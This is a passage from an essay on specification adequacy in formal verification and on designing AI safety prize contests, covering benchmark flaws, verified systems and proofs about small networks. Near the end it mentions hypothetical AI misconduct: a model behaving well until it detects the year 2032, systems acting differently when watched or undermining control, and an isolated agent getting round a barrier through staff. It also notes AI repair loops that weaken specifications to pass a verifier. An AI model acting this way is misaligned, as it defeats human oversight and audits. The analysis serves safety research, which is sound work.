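Nair and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with four different setups on their main dataset, which combines 350 existing Lean tasks from two benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. The results are weak evidence of how often the specifications were right. Of 756 attempts on VERINA tasks, 185 passed all the tests, 357 ended in harness errors, 112 were inconclusive and 102 had no usable result. Nair and colleagues acknowledge this and don't count harness errors as faulty specifications, but someone who read only the pass rates could easily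 do so.

The reference specifications were also unreliable. One CLEVER task is to compute the area of a triangle. The reference's condition applies only when the base is zero, so it doesn't constrain the answer for any real triangle. For a base of 2 and a height of 3, it accepts an area of 999. GPT-5.6 Sol had written the right formula, half the base times the height, but comparing that formula with the reference would count against the model.

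Another task is to add two whole numbers. Nair and colleagues read the reference as meaning the same as *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + *y*, and they treat an automated search's failure to prove the equivalence as inconclusive. As they print it, though, the reference is true of every function, which takes one line to prove:

```lean
theorem any_function (f : ℤ → ℤ → ℤ) (x y : ℤ) :
    ∃ result, f x y = result → result - x - y = 0 :=
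  ⟨x + y, fun _ => by omega⟩
```

The reference requires that some number `result` exist such that *if* the function returns `result`, then `result` is the correct sum. The proof can set `result` to the correct sum, which satisfies this condition whatever the function returns. A function that returns 999 for 1 + 1 therefore meets the reference, and the search found no equivalence because there is none. Replacing the arrow after `f x y = result` with "and" would fix the reference.

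Nair and colleagues discuss four tasks in detail, and in two of them the reference specification accepts wrong answers. Four tasks are too few to estimate an error rate, but the requirements were simple enough for a schoolchild to understand. People writing a reference specification for a new safety property would have much less to guide them.

### Reading a specification back

Amster and colleagues check a specification by comparing it with the original requirement in plain English, without tests or a formal reference. As with the automated judge of Herald's translations, one language model translates the formal text into English and a second compares the translation with the original wording. The first model never sees the requirement, because a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to interpret whatever follows as sorting.

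In one case, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The specification had the right form but used the wrong index, so it required removing the last element instead. The first model's output described the result as containing "all elements except the last one", and the second model detected that this contradicted the requirement.

The test collection has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal text, in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. About a third contain a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as a double negation. Without these, a model could score well by detecting edits, without determining whether they changed the meaning.

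Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful texts it accepted and the share of unfaithful texts it rejected. The two-step method scored between 87.9 and 93.1 percent, depending on the language. A single model given both texts and the same list of hints scored between 83.0 and 88.9 percent. The two-step method did worse when the second model was also given the formal text.

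Most of the two-step method's average gain came from accepting more of the faithful texts. In Lean, it caught 88.4 percent of the unfaithful statements, while the single model caught 95.9 percent. Catching unfaithful statements matters more for safety, because a missed fault can make a proof worthless, while a false alarm only takes some of a reviewer's time. An organiser who works in Lean might therefore do better with the single model.

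The faults were also rather crude. Of the 665 unfaithful Lean statements, 293 were just the original with "not" in front, and real mistakes are usually subtler. Reading back helped better judges less. When the judge saw the formal text too, the gain was up to 27 points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the strongest.

This method has a great advantage for a safety challenge because it needs only a requirement in words, which every safety property has. But the comparison can be no more precise than those words. If the requirement is "no serious harm" and the specification limits a harm score to 0.1, an accurate translation won't show whether 0.1 is low enough.

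### What 298 verified C programs guaranteed

Most of these collections use planted faults, but Wang and Sun (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, studied specifications that an AI system had written on its own. Their system, VeriGen-C, turns a requirement in natural language into a C program and its specification. It then repairs them until Frama-C, a verifier for C, accepts the result or it runs out of attempts.

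VeriGen-C produced 298 verified programs from 435 tasks. A second check compared their specifications with the requirements and rejected 51, about one in six. Seventeen of the rejected specifications contained only general conditions, such as staying within permitted memory, and nothing specific to the task. The others contradicted the requirement or were too unclear to match with it.

For this check, a language model breaks the requirement into clauses and looks for the part of the specification that corresponds to each one. Fixed rules then decide whether to accept the specification. An expert in C verification labelled all 298 programs without seeing the results, and the labels matched 290 of the check's decisions. In four of the eight disagreements, the check had accepted a specification that contradicted the requirement.

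That is impressive agreement, but about a low standard. A specification passes if it captures at least one branch of the required behaviour, so some of the 247 accepted programs may guarantee only part of what the user wanted. Wang and Sun acknowledge this, and the standard is a sensible way to filter out empty specifications. It would be a poor way to award a safety prize, because a specification that covers only one danger out of four would pass. Since there was only one expert, the study also doesn't show whether two experts would have agreed with each other.

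Here the expert's reading of the requirement is the standard for what it means. Experts can read safety requirements too, but Wang and Sun count a requirement as clear only if it names the inputs, where the result appears and at least one rule specific to the task. "The system must not cause serious harm" would meet none of these conditions.

### Where verified systems went wrong

Benchmarks consist mostly of short, self-contained functions. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three much larger programs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each has 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code and uses notoriously difficult protocols to keep data consistent across several servers even when messages are lost.

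Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs. None were in the protocols, although the team had searched there specifically. Mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs, so verification worked very well for the part it covered.

Eleven bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server treated a single read from the network as a client's whole request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. A client could also hide a second command inside the name of a data item, which made the server give wrong answers to later requests. Chapar's servers were designed for a reliable network but communicated through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old.

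In these cases the proofs were valid, but their assumptions about the surroundings were false. This is a failure of coverage, as when the tank floods because more rain falls than the world model allows. It happened even though computer networks are man-made and thoroughly documented.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make the tools accept incorrect programs. Only two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification, for example, didn't guarantee that a request duplicated by the network would take effect only once.

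Two out of 16 offers only limited reassurance about specification adequacy, because it comes from just three systems, all research prototypes. More importantly, their designers didn't have to invent the main property. IronFleet and Verdi aimed for linearizability, which roughly means that a group of servers behaves like a single server handling one request at a time. Computer scientists had defined and studied it long before. A safety challenge about an AI system's effects on people would have no such established property to use.

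The faulty parts were also small, typically a few hundred lines, so testers know where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that focuses testing on the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

Verifying more of the system reduces how much must be trusted without proof, but doesn't eliminate it. seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, doesn't depend on another operating system that could have bugs. Its proof, like those of the three distributed systems, can still be trusted only as far as its specification, the verification tools and the hardware.

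### Lahiri's grand challenge

In *Intent Formalization* (2026), Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research argues that computer scientists should treat the specification itself as the main problem. Lahiri calls for a sustained research effort to translate what users want into specifications that software can check. AI now writes code faster than people can review it, and the code usually looks right. Lahiri says that whether AI makes software "more reliable or merely more abundant" depends on closing the gap between what the user meant and what the program does.

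Even very simple requests can be ambiguous. Someone who asks a program to "remove duplicates" from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. A language model will choose one without asking. A proof cannot settle which result the user wanted, and Lahiri concludes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", where an oracle is a source that always gives the right answer.

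Under the proposal, a few tests at the ambiguous points may be enough for ordinary code, while more critical programs would get complete specifications and proofs. In some narrow fields, people can write the specification in a special-purpose language and generate the program from it. A system called 3DGen did this for 20 network formats, starting from their published prose descriptions.

Lahiri's group also has a way to measure specifications before any program exists. It starts from pairs of inputs and correct outputs, and the specification should accept all of them. Then the software alters the outputs, and the specification should reject as many of the altered pairs as possible. (Lahiri calls these two properties soundness and completeness. Agarwal and colleagues use the same words the other way round.)

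GPT-4 wrote one specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats, but it used "if" where it needed "if and only if", so an empty list always satisfies it. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". Across the set, the method exposed three wrong labels and two inconsistent specifications that people had missed.

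Only the user can settle some questions, so the software should choose carefully which ones to ask. TiCoder, another system from the same line of work, has a language model write several candidate programs, finds an input on which their outputs differ and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent when they used TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but it lends some support to a similar suggestion by Dalrymple and colleagues, which is to ask people about cases where candidate specifications differ.

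TiCoder has one user, whose answer is final. This is a difficulty for safety properties, which concern the developer, the regulator and everyone the system might harm, because these people may answer differently. Lahiri's proposal doesn't address such disagreement, and it doesn't need to, because it is a programme for reliable software.

Lahiri acknowledges that much of his evidence comes from his own collaborators and concerns small functions. His article lists seven open problems, including how to handle changes to existing code and how to fit specifications into developers' daily work. The first problem on the list includes the question of what a postcondition would mean for a machine-learning pipeline, and a challenge to prove an AI system safe would have to start with that question.

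### Will cheaper proofs lead to better specifications?

An optimist could reply that the problem will shrink. Specifications are shorter than programs, so people can read them even when they can't read the code. Once proofs become easy to produce, people can also spend their effort on the specification and use the prover to test it.

Fonseca and colleagues note that developers gain confidence in a specification because it is often smaller and simpler than the implementation. In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) measured the difference in length on 72 real coding projects, though the specifications were in ordinary language. An AI model read each conversation between a developer and a coding assistant, along with the resulting code, and wrote a specification. On average, the specification was 5.6 times shorter than the code change.

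To test whether the specification left out anything important, Paltenghi and Chandra gave it to a fresh AI agent that had seen neither the conversation nor the code, and asked the agent to write the program again. The rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 for agreement with the original, and 5.74 after the specifications were revised further. The conversation and the accepted code are the reference for what the program should do, so a specification that reproduces a mistake in the code can still score well. A new safety property would have no accepted system to rebuild for this kind of test.

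One example shows how far people can shorten a specification. The code change ran to over 100,000 characters, and the specification to under 10,000, with 34 separate requirements. The developer's summary was much shorter and accurate, but the program rebuilt from it didn't compile, failed to distinguish two kinds of error and scored 0.5. A short specification may be easy to read because it leaves out important decisions.

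Brevity is also no protection against mistakes. The faulty specification for common elements was two lines long, and expert reviewers still called it strong.

The second half of the optimists' reply is more convincing. Proofs are getting easier to produce. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report in *AxDafny* that their system supplied the missing proof steps for 725 of the 782 programs in DafnyBench, or 92.7 percent. A 2024 system managed 68 percent. When proving takes little effort, a reviewer can write a deliberately useless program, such as one that returns an empty list, and find out at once whether it meets the specification. The reviewer can also state a consequence that should follow from the specification and see whether the prover can derive it. Aleph's corrections to PutnamBench similarly came out of proof attempts.

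But somebody has to think of the useless program first. Breen and colleagues also had their system write programs for contest problems with ready-made specifications, and it produced verified programs for 127 of the 200 easy and medium problems. Only 38 of those programs passed the original contest's tests. The others all ran out of time or memory, which the specifications generally didn't limit, and none gave a wrong answer. Slow translation from Dafny to Python explains some of the failures, and the rest came from programs that were easy to verify but too slow to use.

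When proofs are easier to get, the average specification can even get worse. Wang and Sun ran the full version of VeriGen-C and a version with the same repair stages but no guidance on writing a good specification. They also asked the model to write a program and specification in a single attempt.

| Method | Verified programs | Rejected because of the specification |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 65 | 12 (18 percent) |
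| Repeated repair without guidance | 183 | 80 (44 percent) |
| Repeated repair with guidance | 298 | 51 (17 percent) |

Repair without guidance nearly tripled the number of verified programs, but the second check rejected almost half of them. The rejection rate may have risen partly because repair got harder tasks through the verifier that the single attempt had not. Still, a system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts can succeed by weakening the specification, and this one evidently did so fairly often. Guidance brought the rejection rate back down, which supports the optimists, provided that someone checks the specifications as well as the proofs.

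It is less clear that any of this extends from ordinary programs to AI agents, which interpret vague instructions and act on the world. *Agents as Software* (2026) describes agents' programming model as "implicit, probabilistic, and only partially specified", and proposes leaving some conditions of a specification in natural language. That may well be the only practical way to describe what an agent should do, but a kernel can't decide whether such conditions hold, so a person or another model would have to judge them.

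## Which safety properties can a checker score, and which contest rules carry over?

People may have to leave part of an agent's specification in ordinary language, but some claims about AI systems are formal almost from the start. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a rule for calculating with them. The claim that a network is right on at least 95 percent of a given set of inputs becomes a mathematical statement once someone defines a right answer. There is no agreed formula for honesty, so "this network is honest" is not a mathematical statement. Claims about the software around a network, such as the program that limits which files it can open, are in between. How much of a verdict a checker can supply depends on how formally the property can be stated.

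### Proving that a network is accurate

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained 151 of these networks, from different random starting points, to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

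A proof of such a bound has two parts. One is a general argument that a certain calculation *C*, applied to the weights of any network *M* of this design, never returns more than the network's true accuracy:

*C*(*M*) ≤ accuracy of *M*.

The other is a record of running the calculation on one network's weights. If the calculation returns 0.95, that network is right on at least 95 percent of inputs.

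The most obvious calculation runs the network on every input. It gives the exact accuracy, but the calculation takes more than 64 times as long with each number added to the input. A calculation that always returns 0 is also valid, since no accuracy is below 0, but the bound is trivial. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes by first working out how the networks operate, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They found that a network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to.

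This explanation allows a shorter proof. Attention takes a weighted average of its inputs, so in the input 5, 40, 12, 9, for example, a mixture of 5s and 12s can't cause a larger error than the worse of the two would alone. The proof therefore only has to check simpler inputs that contain the largest number, the last number (where the network gives its answer) and at most one other value. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to 64³, and the calculation takes about four million times fewer operations.

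| Calculation | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92 percent |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3 percent |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers as one worst case | 2 million | 70.2 percent |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9 percent |

The shorter proofs are weaker because they use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out, even though those worst cases may not be able to occur together. Suppose one part of a network adds *y* to a score and another subtracts *y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. A proof that bounds each part separately has to allow for 0 from the first and −10 from the second, so it can only show that the total is at least −10. The averaging trick moves the average of one part into the other before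 taking the worst case, which recovers much of the loss.

A proof based on a tidy explanation of a trained network can't establish all of the network's accuracy, because the network always deviates a little from the explanation. These deviations mostly cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way unless someone can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues bounded one approximated part of their network with a standard matrix method alone, the proved accuracy fell from 63 percent to about 0.0003 percent for roughly the same amount of calculation. They call this build-up of unexplained noise a key obstacle.

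### Larger inputs and larger networks

The method works well on longer inputs, but larger and more complicated networks are harder. For lists of 20 numbers, running the network on every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but checking the simpler inputs established an average accuracy of 88.4 percent in under two minutes.

The networks in that study lacked multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks that ordinary transformers contain alongside attention. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 59. They found that the MLP in effect estimates the area under a curve with rectangles, one for each neuron. Mathematicians know how to bound the error of such an estimate, so Yip and colleagues could bound the MLP's output without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. They set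 a modest standard for success, counting any relative error below 100 percent.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their calculation ran three times faster than trying every input, and it proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks operate, and Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound on accuracy from either.

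People had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a more general recipe. It starts from a crosscoder, a network that researchers train to describe the activity in many layers of another network with a single list of features. The proof then passes an error bound from layer to layer:

error after a layer ≤ *K* × error before it + new error in that layer,

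where *K* limits how much the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound passes 100 after ten layers, however small the real error is. In tests on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the recipe gave an informative bound for a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. The leading language models are vastly larger. Better automatic provers won't close this gap by themselves, because what is missing is an explanation of the network that leaves little noise.

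### What an accuracy prize would show

A prize for compact proofs would be easy to score. Wu and colleagues use a fixed program that takes a network and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid whatever the explanation, so a false explanation can't raise it above the true accuracy. Entrants could submit explanations from any source, and the organiser could rank them by bound and running time. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for a similar purpose, grading explanations of a network on accuracy and simplicity.

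The winner would have shown that one network reaches a certain average on a defined set of inputs. For the four-number task, a bound of 95.3 percent leaves nearly 800,000 inputs on which the network may be wrong, and an attacker would look for those. Gross and colleagues bound separate groups of inputs, so they can give more weight to unusual ones, but someone has to decide which ones matter. Their theorem applies to any measure of performance "for which we have a formal specification", which covers finding the largest of four numbers but not answering a medical question well.

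Another gap is that the general arguments concern exact real numbers, while the running program rounds. Gross and colleagues describe two extra error bounds that would connect the theorem to the program, but leave that work for later. Unless a contest required those bounds, the winning theorem would be about a slightly different network from the one in use.

### Small changes to the input

A checker can also score claims that a network's behaviour changes little when its input changes slightly. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to tools that safety auditors might use to read a language model's internal activity. These tools are simpler stand-in networks that turn a layer's activity into a short list of labelled features. In their example, the features for a request relate to cultivating a pathogen, so an auditor would block the request.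 After a small change of wording, the features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

Ladner and Althoff call a stand-in δ-equivalent to the model at a given layer if, for every activity pattern in a defined set, each coordinate of its output is within δ of the value it is supposed to reproduce. They certified such bounds for GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The bounds got worse in later layers, but so did the differences they found by direct attack, so overestimation by the verifier can't explain the trend. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the certified difference by about 90 percent. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a rewording.

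They also warn that a stand-in would get a perfect score for stability if it always showed the same safe features, whatever the model was doing. To prevent this cheat, a contest would also have to require a small δ, since a stand-in that ignores the model can't reproduce its activity.

The certificates cover one layer at a time. Current verifiers can't follow a whole set of reworded sentences through the full model, so Ladner and Althoff built a separate set of activity patterns at each layer. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies how attention behaves near a given input, but its multi-layer demonstration covers only four layers of an artificial transformer. A winning entry in such a contest today would show that an auditing tool is reliable at one point in a small model, for the rewordings someone had listed. That would be useful to the auditor, but the model could still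 be unsafe.

### The software around the system

Isolation and access control are properties of ordinary programs, and their meaning is largely formal already. Suppose an AI agent must not learn a secret key. Write view(*x*, *s*) for everything the agent can observe when the rest of the computer starts in state *x* and the key is *s*. Isolation then requires that

view(*x*, *s*) = view(*x*, *s*′)

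for every starting state *x* and every two keys *s* and *s*′. If the agent sees exactly the same thing whatever the key is, it can't learn the key.

A checker can verify a proof of this, and most people who build secure systems would agree that it expresses what they want, though they might disagree about what belongs in the view. For example, a service might answer every request with "done" but take a second longer when the key begins with 7. The theorem is true if the view contains only the text of replies, but false if it also contains the time they take, from which the agent can learn something about the key. This is a small example of the world-model gap, and the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found at the edges of verified systems suggest that it will occur in practice.

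Getting the specification right also takes more work than its length suggests. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that the team behind seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, had to revise its formal specifications extensively before they matched the intended behaviour.

A winning entry would show that an agent can't get past the barrier by any route in the model, however clever the agent is. I think this would be the strongest safety result a checker could currently certify, because it doesn't depend on understanding the network. But it wouldn't cover what the agent does through the routes it is allowed to use. For example, an agent that can't open a file can still write to an employee who has access to it, and even a perfectly isolated agent can still give bad advice.

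### Honesty and harm

Honesty has no formula that people would accept in the same way. If an organiser defined it as giving only true answers, an honest system that made a mistake would fail, and one that misled people with carefully chosen truths would pass. Requiring the system's answers to match its beliefs would be closer to the ordinary meaning, but someone would then have to define a network's beliefs in terms of its weights and activity. Researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads a supposed belief from the internal activity, and ask for a proof that the answers always match the probe's reading. But if the probe had only learned to predict the coming answer, the theorem would be easy to prove and wouldn't show that the system is honest.

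The organiser could instead require the system to give the same answer whether or not there are signs that someone is watching. This requirement is formal once people have listed the signs. It would be useful to know whether a system meets it, although a system that lies consistently would also do so.

Harm is no easier to formalise, since any formula has to include somebody's choice of what counts as normal. For both properties, a winning entry would show that the system satisfies the chosen formula, but would leave open whether the formula captures the property. The organiser should at least name the prize after the formula, such as "gives the same answer with and without these 40 signs of observation", because "provably honest" would overstate the result. It may be more useful to pay people for proposed definitions and for counterexamples to them, with human judges, until a definition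 survives long enough to be worth proving that a system meets it.

### Fix the statement before entries open

The least controversial rule to carry over from mathematics contests to a safety challenge is to publish one official statement and one software version in advance. For contests with olympiad problems, Myers asks organisers to publish their conventions for writing formal statements well in advance, so that entrants can practise on similar statements and nobody gains by chance from the organiser's style. He notes that the second AIMO contest published detailed conventions for the English and typesetting of its problems. A safety challenge can go further and publish the statement itself, which an olympiad has to keep secret until the day. Without one official text, people end up using different versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list several editions of miniF2F in common use and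 complain that papers often don't specify which one they tested.

They propose six release standards for formal benchmarks:

- Publish unproved statements with `proof_wanted` instead of `sorry`, so that no proof can cite them.
- Turn off the Lean feature that silently adds undeclared variables.
- Run basic checks for arithmetic traps.
- Keep axioms out of the problem files.
- Name the versions of Lean and Mathlib.
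- Capture every requirement in the problem, not only the main claim.

Most of these cost almost nothing and would work for a safety challenge. The arithmetic checks could matter even more there than in mathematics. Suppose a specification requires a car's distance to an obstacle, minus its stopping distance, to be at least 0. If the author uses natural numbers, every car meets it:

```lean
theorem always_safe (gap stopping : ℕ) : 0 ≤ gap - stopping :=
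  Nat.zero_le _
```

A car that is 5 metres from a wall and needs 30 metres to stop passes a check that the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance is at least 0, because subtraction on Lean's natural numbers makes 5 − 30 equal to 0.

To apply the rule about axioms to a world model, the organiser should write the model's claims, such as "the inflow is at most 5", as assumptions of the theorem rather than as axioms, so that readers can see them and software can test whether they contradict each other. The organiser still needs comparator or something equally strict, even with `proof_wanted`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that `proof_wanted` prevents shortcuts such as native evaluation, but that can only be true until someone enters, because an entrant has to restate the theorem and prove it.

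Capturing every requirement is the contest standard that doesn't transfer easily to safety challenges. The auditor of an olympiad problem can check each part of the written question, but a safety challenge has no complete list of requirements.

Freezing the software version has a drawback too. An organiser who chose a version of Lean in June 2026 and refused to change it would have spent the summer accepting proofs from a checker with eight known holes. It would be better to freeze the statement, allow only security fixes to the checker, and recheck every entry after each fix. If the official statement is wrong, though, everyone will be proving the same wrong theorem. For a safety challenge, the organiser also has to freeze the AI system's weights and surrounding software, and the developer may have replaced them by the time someone wins.

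### Ask for a good example and pay for a bad one

Vacuous statements in benchmarks such as CombiBench suggest a second requirement: the organiser should supply an example that satisfies all the assumptions. For one step of the water tank, this takes a single line:

```lean
example : ∃ x i : ℤ, x ≤ 95 ∧ i ≤ 5 := ⟨50, 3, by omega⟩
```

A level of 50 and an inflow of 3 meet both conditions, so the assumptions don't contradict each other. In a model of road traffic, finding an example and proving that it qualifies could take weeks. Even then, the example shows only that the assumptions can hold, perhaps in conditions no customer will ever meet, such as a dry, empty road. Recorded data would make a better test. The organiser could check that the model allows every measurement taken from a real tank or road over a year. A single recorded inflow of 12 would show that the limit of 5 is too low before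 anyone had proved anything.

Myers encourages people to write formal solutions to his problem statements for a related reason. He considers the risk of mistakes high until someone has formalised a human solution. The organiser of a safety challenge could similarly check whether the specification accepts a simple system that engineers already understand.

Neither test detects a specification that is too lenient. To find one, the organiser could pay anyone who submits a useless or harmful system together with a proof that it meets the specification. ARIA's red teams and the "hacks" on Codeforces are precedents. The stand-in that always shows safe features is the kind of entry this bounty should attract. Lean can check the proof, but people have to decide whether the system is useless or harmful. That is easy for a drain that empties the town's water supply and harder for a chatbot that flatters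 its users.

If a loophole is worth $10,000 as a bug report and $1 million as a winning entry, whoever finds it will keep quiet and enter. The bounty should therefore come first, and the main prize should open only after a period in which nobody has broken the specification. Each repair restarts this period, so the contest could be delayed by months. A period without reports is also weak evidence that the specification is sound if few capable people were looking, and the organiser can't tell from the lack of reports how many were.

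### Have two teams write the specification

Two teams could formalise the same requirement independently and then try to prove their versions equivalent. Myers similarly suggests that when a solution already exists for another formal version of an olympiad problem, people add a proof that one version implies the other. In the Riemann case, software confirmed that the new theorem matched a statement other people had written earlier.

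Even for standard mathematics this takes work. When researchers first released ProofNet, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, so they defined one as a closed set that equals its set of cluster points. A later edition uses the definition since added to Mathlib. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a mathematician would switch between the two without comment, but in Lean someone first has to prove that they are equivalent. Two independent models of a hospital or a power grid would differ in far more places, and writing the specification would take at least twice as much work.

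A safety challenge can sometimes skip the proof that two teams' versions of a requirement are equivalent. If one team requires a robot to stay 2 metres from people and the other requires it to move slowly indoors, the organiser can demand both. A mathematics contest can't do this, because adding a condition changes the problem. But the combined demands may rule out every useful system. The equivalence proof is still worth attempting, because a failure shows where the teams understood the requirement differently.

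Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than it looks. If each team has a 10 percent chance of overlooking a given danger and their mistakes are independent, there is a 1 percent chance that both will overlook it. But if they worked from the same brief, trained at the same universities and used the same language model, that chance could be close to 10 percent. Proving their two specifications equivalent won't reveal a danger that neither team thought of.

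### Limit what the judges decide

The contests also suggest that people should judge only what a machine can't, such as whether the answer to a "determine" problem is genuine or whether a short formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. In a safety challenge, the judges would approve the specification, the world model and all the definitions before entries opened and have no say afterwards, so entrants would know that nobody could change the criteria.

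This makes a lot depend on one decision. The text to approve could run to thousands of lines. It needs both readers who know the application and readers who know Lean, and even good readers will miss some errors.

A strict version of the rule would also throw away evidence. The short proof of Erdős problem 124, for example, was a sign that the statement was easier than people thought. Judges should be free to read winning proofs for signs like this. If they find that the statement was wrong, a sensible compromise would be to pay the entrant, who met the requirements, and announce that the result doesn't establish safety.

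### Does such a prize divert effort?

Critics could still object to a contest that follows all these rules. A prize attracts people to the properties that a checker can score, and those aren't the ones that worry people most. Researchers might spend years on accuracy bounds for toy networks while deception and misuse get less attention. Companies might also advertise a narrow theorem as proof that their product is safe.

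A contest from 2026 gives this objection something to bite on. The Alignment Research Center, or ARC, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI safety, launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the contest platform AIcrowd and at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. Entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a network and a computing budget, and has to predict the average activity of the network's neurons over random inputs. The program returns numbers, not proofs. According to AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the score is

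error in the final layer × the larger of 0.1 and the share of the computing budget used.

An entry with an error of 0.02 that uses half its budget scores 0.01, and lower scores are better. Scoring requires no human judgment. But the networks have random weights, so they haven't learned any behavior, including deception.

The organisers reply that estimation is a component of something larger. AIcrowd explains that a capable AI system is unlikely to be fooled by staged tests, so running it on many inputs may not reveal whether it would undermine human control in unusual situations. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates why looking inside a model could help. Suppose a network does something only when three independent conditions hold, each on about one in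 a million inputs. Observing this behaviour would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that can beat sampling on wide random networks without running the network at all. Hilton's team has tried related methods on language models with one to four layers. Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case estimates of this kind might get around the noise that ruins their worst-case proofs. Trained networks are still the ultimate goal, according to AIcrowd, and the contest can't show whether the methods will work on them. The contest also works only where the organisers can find the right answer some other way, which nobody can do for a rare catastrophe in a real system.

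I find the reply convincing for research but much less so for publicity. A prize doesn't necessarily take people away from harder problems. AIMO's contests attracted more than a thousand teams through Kaggle, and most people who would enter a safety contest there are probably not working on deception now. But a regulator or customer who hears that a system has won a safety prize may well stop asking questions. An organiser can reduce that risk by publishing the larger safety argument alongside the theorem and listing every part that remains unproved. For an isolation prize, the list would include the hardware, the suppliers and the employees the agent is still allowed to write to.
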